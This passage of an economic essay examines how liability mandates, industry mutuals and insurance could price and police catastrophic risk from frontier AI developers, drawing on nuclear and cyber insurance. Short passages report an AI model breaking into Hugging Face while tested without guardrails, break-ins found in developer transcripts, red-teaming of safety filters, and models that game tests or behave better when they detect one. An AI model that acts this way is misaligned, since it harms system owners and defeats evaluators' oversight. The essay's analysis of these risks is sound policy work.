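The people best able to judge how dangerous an AI developer's systems are, apart from its own staff, probably work for its competitors. These people build similar models and know which safety tests are easy to pass. Competitors have little reason to inspect one another now, but they would if they had to pay for one another's accidents. American nuclear operators have been under such a rule since the 1970s, and several writers want to adapt it for AI.

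### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the early years of nuclear power, insurers wouldn't cover the plants, and electricity companies were reluctant to build them without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the whole industry can owe after an accident. The Act was meant to guarantee money for victims and to remove the fear of huge claims that kept private companies out, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*. Today the industry's money for paying claims comes in two layers.

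The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of cover for harm to the public. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025.

Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident causes more than $500 million of damage. The owners of all large reactors then share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer can provide about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners can owe up to 5% more, which brings the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides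 whether to provide more.

A $10 billion accident would therefore cost owners $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused it would pay the same share as everyone else, although it would probably also have lost a reactor. The worst American accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, did not reach the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the first-layer cover available at the time.

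The liability cap is a subsidy that doesn't appear in any budget. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, victims or taxpayers would bear nearly $84 billion of it. If a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap would save its owner an average of about $840,000 a year, not much less than the $1.1 million premium.

### Inspections that affect a company's insurance

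American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends engineers to inspect the sites it covers, partly to collect what its *Engineering for Safety* calls "underwriting and rating information". The results help determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this factor correlates with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is mostly private. So premiums have depended to some extent on how safe inspectors found a site to be.

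The same article cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core. The result was about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. That is impressive, but insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so their premiums would have implied a high accident rate even if they had just been unsure of the risk.

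The surcharges can't have worried operators much. A large reactor sells about $1.1 million of electricity a day at $45 per megawatt-hour, so even a doubled premium would cost it only one more day's sales per year.

Two other bodies have more power over operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, that covers damage to the operators' own plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout notes that NEIL's members must belong to INPO. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and only NEIL currently sells it. An operator that lost its INPO membership could therefore be unable to meet this requirement.

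NEIL also makes operators pay for one another's losses. Captive International reports that NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay if charged.

INPO's reviews are harsh but private, and chief executives take part in them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) observed that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time three decades later. Those figures measure reliability rather than safety, and government regulation also changed over those years. A case Trout takes from the political scientist Joseph Rees is more telling. When a power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the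 federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Reddy, a commentator on AI insurance, suggests that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that others' negligence could cost them money. The shared bill was probably too small to be the main reason. If a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of triggering the full $158 million charge, it costs the owner of another reactor an average of $15,800 a year. Operators had more to fear from a second accident turning the public against nuclear power altogether. Trout also lists fragile public trust among the reasons that self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and the threat of government action.

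The second layer doesn't separate safe operators from risky ones. Operators owe the same amount for every reactor. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the scheme to be open to all licensees and compulsory for them, so operators can't expel a dangerous member.

### Five developers and a $10 billion loss

Suppose five AI developers agree that if any of them causes a $10 billion loss, each will pay $2 billion. Four are safe, with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the loss, and the fifth is risky, with a 2% chance. The table shows what each pays in an average year if all of them can afford their share.

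| Arrangement | Each safe developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own losses | $10 million | $200 million |
| All five share losses equally | $48 million | $48 million |
| The risky developer is expelled | $10 million | $200 million |

If developers share losses equally, the risky one pays less than its own expected losses, while each safe one pays nearly five times its own. Without inspections, safe developers would rather stay out, so the arrangement again suffers from adverse selection.

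Sharing also creates moral hazard. Suppose the risky developer could cut its chance of causing the loss to 0.1% by spending $100 million a year on precautions. If it paid for its own losses, it would save $190 million a year in expected losses, so it would buy the precautions. In the pool it would save only $38 million, so it wouldn't buy them. But each of the other four would also save $38 million, which gives them a reason to find out who is risky and demand a change.

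The other members can press the risky developer to take the precautions by threatening to expel it. It would pay an average of $200 million a year outside the pool, compared with $110 million if it took the precautions and stayed. If it can't reduce its risk, the others can expel it or charge it $200 million a year to remain.

A bond might induce a risky developer to reveal itself, but the pool's terms don't, so the developer's competitors have to discover the risk by inspecting the developer. This is a form of underwriting, and the hope is that competitors will do it better than an ordinary insurer because they know what to look for.

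Each developer would prefer somebody else to pay for the inspections. If a competent team costs $100 million a year, none of the four would hire it alone to save $38 million. But if they split the cost equally, each would pay $25 million and gain $13 million overall. So the pool needs a joint inspection body with compulsory dues, much like INPO.

Even then, the inspections pay for themselves only when losses are likely enough. If the yearly risk is 0.001% for each safe developer and 0.1% for the risky one, expelling the risky developer saves the other four about $8 million a year in total. They would spend $100 million to find out who was risky only if the shared loss were at least about $126 billion and they could all pay their share.

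Members of a small pool watch one another more closely because each bears a larger share of any loss. A reactor's owner bears about 1% of a neighbour's second-layer bill, whereas each developer in the AI plan would bear 20% of a competitor's loss. But the larger share also makes each bill much larger. An accident that would cost $100 million per reactor would cost each developer $2 billion.

### When expulsion is no threat, or too great a threat

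A judgment-proof developer might be glad to leave the pool. If the risky developer is worth only $2 billion, going uninsured costs it an average of $40 million a year, less than the $48 million it pays as a member. Expelling it would protect the other developers but leave the public with a dangerous company that can't pay for its accidents.

A law could solve this by forbidding developers to operate without cover, as federal rules in effect do for nuclear operators. Expulsion would then close a company down, and its competitors could take its customers. If all five developers are safe, expelling one leaves the others' contributions at $10 million each. But if each of the other four would gain $100 million a year from the expelled company's customers, all four would vote to expel it. An outsider couldn't tell whether they had done so because the company was dangerous or because they wanted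 its customers.

Developers could also collude to keep standards lax. Suppose all five have a 2% annual risk of an accident that does $100 billion of harm, but the law caps the pool's liability at $10 billion per accident. A strict standard would cut the risk to 0.1% but cost each developer $300 million a year in delayed releases. Each developer's average contribution to the pool would fall from $200 million to $10 million a year. That saves less than the standard costs, so all five would reject it, even though it would prevent an average of $1.9 billion of harm per developer each year.

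Because of these problems, an outside authority should decide on expulsions and help set the standards. Competitors' engineers could supply the evidence, as INPO did when it took its warnings to the regulator.

Developers would also expose valuable secrets to their rivals' engineers. This was a smaller problem for the power companies that founded INPO, since most had regional monopolies and lost few customers by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. The pool could hire its own inspectors and bind them to secrecy, but the less evidence competitors see, the more the pool resembles an ordinary insurer that employs good engineers.

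### Trout's mandate and the proposed AI mutual

In 2024, Trout compared AI to nuclear power and proposed a liability regime based on the comparison. If a frontier AI system caused a catastrophe, its developer would be strictly liable, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout expected insurers to pool their money because the risk would be too large for any one of them. With no competitors to undercut them, they could fund safety research and share what they learned from inspections.

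The liability cap would be a hidden subsidy, as it is for reactors. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap would save a developer with a 0.1% yearly risk an average of $800 million a year, and one with a 2% risk 20 times as much, $16 billion. Trout argues that developers already can't pay damages beyond their assets, so a cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them bear more of the risk than they do now. This is a good argument for developers worth less than the cap, but a richer developer would escape damages it could have paid.

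Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) compares two kinds of compulsory insurance. One is broad and shallow, with many companies buying perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little, because the largest companies would insure themselves through *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and other insurers would wait for claims and base their prices on them.

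Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to a few leading developers and a short list of catastrophes, but requires at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harms from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Insurers would need strong credit ratings, and developers couldn't meet the requirement with captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

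A developer with a captive insurer stakes its own money, as it would with a bond, but if every large developer would choose a captive, the choice doesn't show which ones are safe. Trout also worries about overconfident developers, and a captive would do little to correct them.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell such policies. They told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year, and that cover well above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Those rates are at least three times the fair price for the risky developer in the example, and 60 to 100 times the fair price for a safe one. If insurers charged every developer that much, their prices wouldn't distinguish safe developers from risky ones.

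Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool like ANI if the developers don't. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members, and developers could lend it engineers. Trout also points out that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, though these successes don't show how often mutuals fail.

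Sharing $2 billion in losses may not give competitors enough reason to inspect one another. If the five developers shared losses of $2 billion instead of $10 billion, expelling the risky one would save each of the others about $7.6 million a year, or $30 million in total. They would need to share losses of about $6.6 billion before a $100 million inspectorate paid for itself. Trout's $2 billion is a minimum, so the proposal allows a larger mandate, but the developers would presumably lobby for a smaller one.

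*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) discusses a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. The paper argues that courts are a poor substitute because they are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The incident reviews may be the most useful part of the proposal for telling safe developers from risky ones, because incidents are far more common than catastrophes. But developers would have a strong incentive not to report their incidents, because the competitors who reviewed them could then raise their premiums or expel them.

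In an earlier opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist pointed to the fire-insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Its members could see from the street whether a house was brick or wood, but AI developers have no such visible sign of one another's safety.

All three writers have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents. Kvist and Dattani co-founded it, and Trout is a research fellow there. The company also promotes AIUC-1, a standard for companies adopting AI (Fortune, 2025). A law that made developers buy insurance or follow insurers' standards could benefit the company. Trout discloses the connection in the December 2025 article and says the company didn't fund the work.

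### Several failures at once

A mutual works best when its members have accidents at different times. NEIL covers a whole industry, yet InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* warns that two losses at the policy limit could put it under financial stress. AI developers train similar models by similar methods, so one newly discovered weakness could affect several at once. If three of the five developers each caused a $10 billion loss in the same year, every member would owe $6 billion, compared with $2 billion for a single loss.

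AI developers might also be least able to pay one another's claims when those claims came due. After a serious AI catastrophe, investors could pull out of the whole industry and governments could order companies to switch off their models. NEIL requires collateral from financially weak members, but doing the same for AI developers would be expensive. Setting aside $2 billion at a 5% cost of capital would cost each developer $100 million a year, ten times a safe developer's average annual losses.

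Inspectors who trust the same tests as the developers will also miss the same dangers.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes a smaller role for the industry pool. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, the pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back the insurance for extreme events. Members could afford these smaller losses more easily, and after a few years their claims records could be used to check whether inspectors had judged the members correctly. However, developers would have less reason to look for catastrophic risks in one another's systems, because the government would pay for most of the damage.

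### Making competitors pay what a bankrupt developer can't

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme that wouldn't need a mutual. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman hopes the developers would then monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems, which companies currently have little reason to develop for others to copy.

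Suppose each of the five developers can pay at most $2 billion, and one causes a $10 billion loss. All five pay $2 billion each, as they would in the equal pool, but here sharing the loss doesn't make anyone less careful. The developer that caused the loss would also have lost $2 billion and gone bankrupt without the scheme, so it has as much reason to avoid an accident as before. Its competitors now have a reason to prevent one too.

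But the other developers can't expel a risky one, because the law would bind them to pay for any frontier developer's catastrophe. The risky developer could also refuse to let them in, and they would have no obvious way to force it. Friedman suggests that developers might set up mutuals voluntarily, as many large American law firms have, and offer more cover to members that adopt more safety practices. A risky developer could decline to join, and its competitors would still have to pay for a catastrophe it caused.

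Friedman would make riskier developers pay a larger share of the cost of other companies' catastrophes. The formula for each share might use computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they give little information about what a developer privately knows. Two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if one had thorough safety testing and the other had almost none.

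The scheme would also focus most scrutiny on the poorest companies. If a start-up with $1 billion caused a $10 billion loss, four large competitors would pay $2.25 billion each. If one of those competitors caused the same loss, it could pay the whole bill and the others would owe nothing. The large companies would therefore have good reason to inspect start-ups, or to lobby for rules that keep them out of the market. Nobody would have much financial reason to inspect the large companies, which are building the most capable models, unless a catastrophe could be big enough to bankrupt one of them.

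Friedman also considers making competitors pay before the responsible developer runs out of money, if its collapse would interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. That would bring back the moral hazard the original rule avoids, and the developers most likely to benefit would be those a government considered too important to lose. Friedman would limit this moral hazard by treating the competitors' payments as loans and cutting the developer off from government grants.

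Developers that work together on safety could face antitrust claims. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive these claims, because courts weigh the benefits of such agreements against the harm to competition, but would add an explicit exemption to be sure. The exemption would need to be narrow enough to cover agreements to share test results but not agreements to keep out a new competitor, since a developer could describe either as a safety measure.

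## Cyber insurance and the AI policies sold in 2026

A mutual would have competitors' engineers judge each developer's risk. Ordinary insurers lack those engineers, but they have sold cover against hacking and data theft since the late 1990s, and that risk also depends on precautions outsiders can't easily see. Their record with this cover is the closest guide to whether an insurer could tell a safe AI company from a risky one.

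### How cyber insurers set their prices

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to enlarge the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and charge less to companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but insurers mostly failed to do this, and that the same will probably happen with AI insurance.

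Insurers had too little data because companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff.

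Insurers also struggled to assess individual companies. They rely mainly on long questionnaires about security practices. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. A closer inspection might find this, but customers and brokers dislike intrusive inspections, so an insurer that insists on one may lose business to a rival.

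Even insurers' claims files don't always show which defences failed. The lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes keep that information out of the record, in case it helps somebody sue.

Most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so two banks of the same size pay about the same even if one is much easier to hack.

A made-up example shows how much the quality of the assessment matters. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are safe, with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million breach, and half are risky, with a 10% chance. On a questionnaire, 95% of the safe companies and 80% of the risky ones pass. A technical scan is more accurate, with 90% of the safe companies passing but only 20% of the risky ones. The table shows the average premium each type pays if the insurer sets one premium for companies that pass and another for those that fail, each equal to that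 group's expected claims per company.

| What the insurer goes by | Safe company pays | Risky company pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and industry only | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Questionnaire | $58,000 | $62,000 | $4,000 |
| Technical scan | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Perfect knowledge | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

A risky company that could make itself safe for $30,000 a year would do so under the scan, because its premiums would fall by $40,000. Under the questionnaire they would fall by only $4,000, so it wouldn't make the change. With no insurance at all, it would make the change to avoid an average of $80,000 in losses. Insurance with a weak assessment can therefore leave companies less careful than they would be without it.

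The example also casts some doubt on the idea that competition keeps assessments shallow. Safe companies pay $18,000 less under the scan, so an insurer with a cheap scan should attract them and leave its rivals with the risky ones. An inspection that costs more than $18,000 wouldn't pay for itself, which may be why many companies get only a questionnaire. The cost of inspection should matter less for frontier AI developers, because at the rates insurers quoted to Trout, $200 million of cover would cost at least $12 million a year, enough to pay for a serious inspection.

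### Scans and compulsory defences

Cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome these problems, according to Trout's (2026) reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. They also agree on some defences customers must have, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

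The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in its September 2026 analysis, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that cyber insurers never acquired tools to examine their customers' security from the inside.

Trout doesn't estimate how many breaches the scans or the required defences prevented. Companies might have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway as ransomware spread. Measuring the insurers' contribution would take a comparison like the one made possible by Michigan's change to fuel-tank insurance, for example between similar companies whose insurers imposed the same requirement at different times.

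Requiring all customers to have a defence such as multi-factor authentication can make them safer, but an insurer then can't use that defence to tell which ones are risky. Continuous scanning is more promising for this purpose because it can keep finding differences between companies that meet the same minimum standard.

Insurers can make money without telling safe customers from risky ones. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That growth is good evidence that insurers can predict their total claims reasonably well. But in the example, an insurer that charged every company $60,000 would also break even, as long as the safe ones kept buying.

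### What a crude premium can still do

Trout concedes that premiums based on size and industry don't reward care, but argues that they can still limit how much risky activity companies take on. A developer that expands pays a higher premium, so it may drop projects that aren't worth the extra cost.

Suppose a safe developer causes an average of $1 million of harm a year for each $100 million of AI business, and a risky one causes $9 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $5 million. If the developers wouldn't otherwise pay for the harm, the premium changes their decisions as follows.

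| Yearly profit before insurance | Decision at either developer | Net effect of the project if safe | Net effect of the project if risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Drop it | Gains $2 million | Loses $6 million |
| $7 million | Go ahead | Gains $6 million | Loses $2 million |
| $12 million | Go ahead | Gains $11 million | Gains $3 million |

The premium stops the risky developer's worst project, but it also stops a worthwhile project at the safe developer. That may be a good trade if risky developers are common or the harm is severe. But the risky developer still has no reason to take precautions, because its premium would stay at $5 million even if it spent $2 million to cut its average harm to $1 million.

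The argument also depends on developers having to buy the insurance. If it were optional, the safe developer would drop it first, because its premium is five times its expected claims.

Revenue is also a poor measure of the risk from some of the most worrying activity. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was being tested for hacking ability with its safety guardrails switched off. An insurer that charged by revenue would have collected nothing for that test. Premiums based on computing power might reflect more of the risk, though they would charge careful and careless experiments the same.

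### Ordinary policies are dropping AI

Most businesses that use AI have never bought AI insurance. Their general policies cover AI risks because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers call this *silent cover*. It accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to a July 2026 report, cited by CSIS, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

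Insurers are now preparing to withdraw that cover. Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, has permission but no current plans to use it.

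An exclusion like Berkley's applies equally to a hospital that tests its AI thoroughly and one that doesn't. Whether a customer's policy has such an exclusion may depend more on the insurer's expertise than on the customer's risk. In American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, Joseph Lam of Verisk expected some insurers with in-house experts to keep covering AI and others to adopt the exclusion because they lacked such experts.

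The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, assessed the risks of generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). It used nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Three problems stand out in its summary: the largest possible losses are too high, average losses are high, and customers know much more about their risk than insurers do.

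Average losses are also hard to estimate. CSIS lists cases ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental of these problems and expects the others to become easier to solve once insurers can see what their customers are doing. This is plausible for average losses, which better data would help insurers predict. It is less convincing for the largest possible loss, because an insurer that knew exactly which developer was risky would still face the same $100 billion claim after a catastrophe.

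The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. Interest was higher at companies that used the technology heavily or had already suffered a serious incident, which the association took as a hint of adverse selection. Eling, Jia and Wang state outright in *Insights* that companies with riskier systems are more likely to seek cover.

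However, an insurer can ask how much a company uses AI and whether it has had an incident. The survey shows that companies with more to lose want more insurance, but it doesn't show that they know anything about their risk that an insurer couldn't find out. As with the Georgia drivers and their deductibles, the pattern might disappear once an insurer accounted for facts like AI use and past incidents.

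### Policies that depend on a test

A few insurers sell cover designed for AI, and some test the AI system before insuring it. Munich Re, a German insurer, has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The company and the customer agree on a target for the system's accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse.

Suppose two companies want to insure tools that screen mortgage applications. One tool makes mistakes in 4% of cases and the other in 8%. If the insurer runs both on 2,000 old applications with known outcomes, it should find about 80 mistakes by the first tool and 160 by the second. Chance would rarely shift either count by more than 25, so the insurer can tell the tools apart before it pays any claims. It can then charge more for the worse tool or refuse to insure it.

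This is underwriting rather than screening, and it works because mistakes are frequent and somebody can check the answers. Even Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can offer performance guarantees for narrow uses where AI has a track record, though they doubt such guarantees help with wider safety risks.

Other specialist policies cover a broader range of harm. Armilla insures against AI errors and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. Testudo's policy covers lawsuits over generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also promotes the AIUC-1 standard, covers up to $50 million per customer. Beazley, a larger insurer, requires customers to answer structured questions about how they manage AI before it covers them. These questions could have the same weaknesses as the cyber questionnaires.

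A certificate distinguishes between companies less finely than a measured error rate does. If a standard has a single pass mark, a company that barely meets it gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds it. An insurer can still use the certificate to set prices or refuse coverage, but only by dividing customers into those who have it and those who don't.

Insurers limit these policies mainly because many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of them. The limits have little to do with how safe each customer is. An insurer that sold $25 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies using the same model could owe $25 billion after a single failure, even if every customer had been careful. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake that produces "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once.

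Insurers of ordinary businesses also bear some of AI developers' risk. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against intellectual-property claims. If an OpenAI model causes other harm, the customer or its insurer may have to pay most of the cost.

Insurers could charge businesses more for using a riskier developer's model. The developer would then lose customers even if it bought no insurance itself. This is still a distant prospect. The Lloyd's Market Association, whose members insure business risks in London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that insurers collect little data on whether customers use AI at all.

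### Cover for frontier developers

The largest developers need far more cover than these policies provide. OpenAI has up to about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is six times the largest specialist limit but only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe. Kalinich said cover is short for developers of the most advanced models because insurers lack capacity, meaning the capital they are willing to put at risk. A safer developer might negotiate somewhat better terms, but it couldn't buy $100 billion of cover because no insurer offers that much.

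In the IPO prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for such an incident, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

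The warning is good evidence that Anthropic can't rely on insurance to cover a catastrophe, but poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Companies list possible disasters in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding the risk. Safe and risky developers would both have reason to include such a warning, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Insurance has already failed to fully cover a loss much smaller than a worst-case AI disaster. Anthropic's IPO prospectus disclosed that insurance didn't fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

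Anthropic could pay for a large accident itself. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. But it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so victims of a catastrophe might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

A developer this wealthy can more easily refuse an intrusive inspection, because it can manage without a few hundred million dollars of cover. If it goes uninsured, an observer can't tell whether it had something to hide or just thought the insurance was poor value.

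For catastrophes, neither the cover limit nor an insurer's refusal reveals much about a particular developer. Prices could reveal more, but insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% for frontier developers in general. A safer developer might get a discount within that range, but nearly all of the price would reflect the insurers' uncertainty about the whole industry.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

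Insurers can sometimes price a new risk without any past claims. Trout points out that every risk was new once, and that testing AI systems is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. Insurers can hire people to attack a model to find its faults (*red-teaming*). They also already know roughly what some consequences cost, such as a copyright lawsuit.

An insurer could combine these facts by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to get a developer's model to help them hack a company. The insurer's red team gets past the developer's filter in 1% of attempts, so about 10 criminals should get help. If one in 100 of those causes a $50 million loss, the average loss is $5 million a year. At a second developer, the red team gets past the filter 10% of the time, so the same calculation gives $50 million a year.

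The least reliable number here is the one in 100, which the insurer has to guess. If the true figure is one in 1,000, both estimates are ten times too high. But the second developer is still ten times as risky as the first, because the error changes both estimates by the same factor. An insurer may therefore be able to rank developers long before it can set an accurate premium.

The ranking depends on the test, and real criminals may find methods that the red team missed. They will also tend to choose whichever model has the weaker filter. The approach is harder to apply to a model that might escape its developer's control, because there is no agreed way to measure the chance of each step.

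Insurers may also be unable to test the most dangerous models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer could demand access before covering a developer, but that works only if the developer wants the cover enough to grant it.

Insurers can also use imagined disasters to estimate losses. The American government's terrorism insurance programme requires such exercises, and Trout recommends them for AI because they identify dangers that nobody has considered, so that insurers can at least discuss them. But greater awareness could also make insurers less willing to offer cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. Trout accepts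 that insurers alerted to catastrophic AI risk will write new exclusions unless policymakers do more.

### Gaming the tests and the reports

A company has a reason to look good on any test that affects its premium. The easiest way is to influence what the insurer examines. Suppose a mortgage tool makes mistakes in 2% of simple applications and 10% of complicated ones. If 90% of the test cases the company supplies are simple, the measured error rate will be 2.8%. If only half the applications in real use are simple, the actual rate will be 6%. The insurer can prevent this by drawing its own random sample from the tool's real work.

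A developer can also change its system after the test. A policy usually lasts a year, so the insurer may end up covering a model it has never examined. The insurer could require a new test for each release, but developers would then have a reason to describe big changes as small updates.

Training can also teach a model to game a test, as Cotra warned about benchmarks. A developer might do this by accident if public descriptions of the test end up in the training data. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model may still behave better when it detects a test.

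Some companies will lie on the questionnaire. In the cyber example, if everyone answered honestly, safe companies would pay $20,000 a year and risky ones $100,000, so a risky company could save $80,000 a year by lying. Insurers can refuse to pay a customer that broke the terms of its policy, so the liar risks losing its $1 million of cover when a breach happens. With a 10% yearly chance of a breach, and a 50% chance that the insurer then discovers the lie, the liar loses an average of $50,000 a year, which is less than it saves. To deter lying, insurers would have to discover more than 80% of the lies, which is harder when lawyers keep the details of a breach off the record.

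An insurer's threat to refuse payment is even weaker against a judgment-proof AI developer. A catastrophe would bankrupt the developer whether or not the insurer paid, and if the insurer refused, the victims would lose the insurance money. A law could make the insurer pay the victims regardless, as some compulsory schemes do, but then the developer would have even less to lose by lying to the insurer.

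Basing premiums on incident reports can also penalize honest companies for monitoring carefully. If an insurer added $1 million to a developer's premium for every serious incident the developer reported, one whose monitoring caught eight of its ten incidents would pay $8 million extra. A more dangerous developer that caught only three of its 30 incidents would look safer, pay only $3 million extra and spend less on monitoring.

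Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report AI incidents, rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. CSIS proposes a federal incident database modelled on one for aviation. Trout also supports sharing incident data, and says data breach reporting laws have made it harder for companies and insurers to hide evidence. A reporting law would make it riskier for a developer to hide an incident it had found, but would do less to reveal incidents that nobody had looked for.

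An insurer could avoid penalising careful monitoring by searching a random sample of each developer's records itself. This would work well for common failures. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a serious error, a random sample of 10,000 would include about ten of them. But Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after finding its four break-ins. If four transcripts in a collection that size recorded break-ins, a random sample of 10,000 would include one of them about once in 12,000 tries. An insurer would have to depend largely on the developer's own search to price failures that rare.

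## Damages for near misses, backed by compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay extra damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have turned into a catastrophe. The developer would pay for both the harm it did and the risk it took, and would have to carry insurance to cover these payments. Near misses should be more common than catastrophes, and a developer is more likely to still be solvent after a near miss.

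### Setting the award

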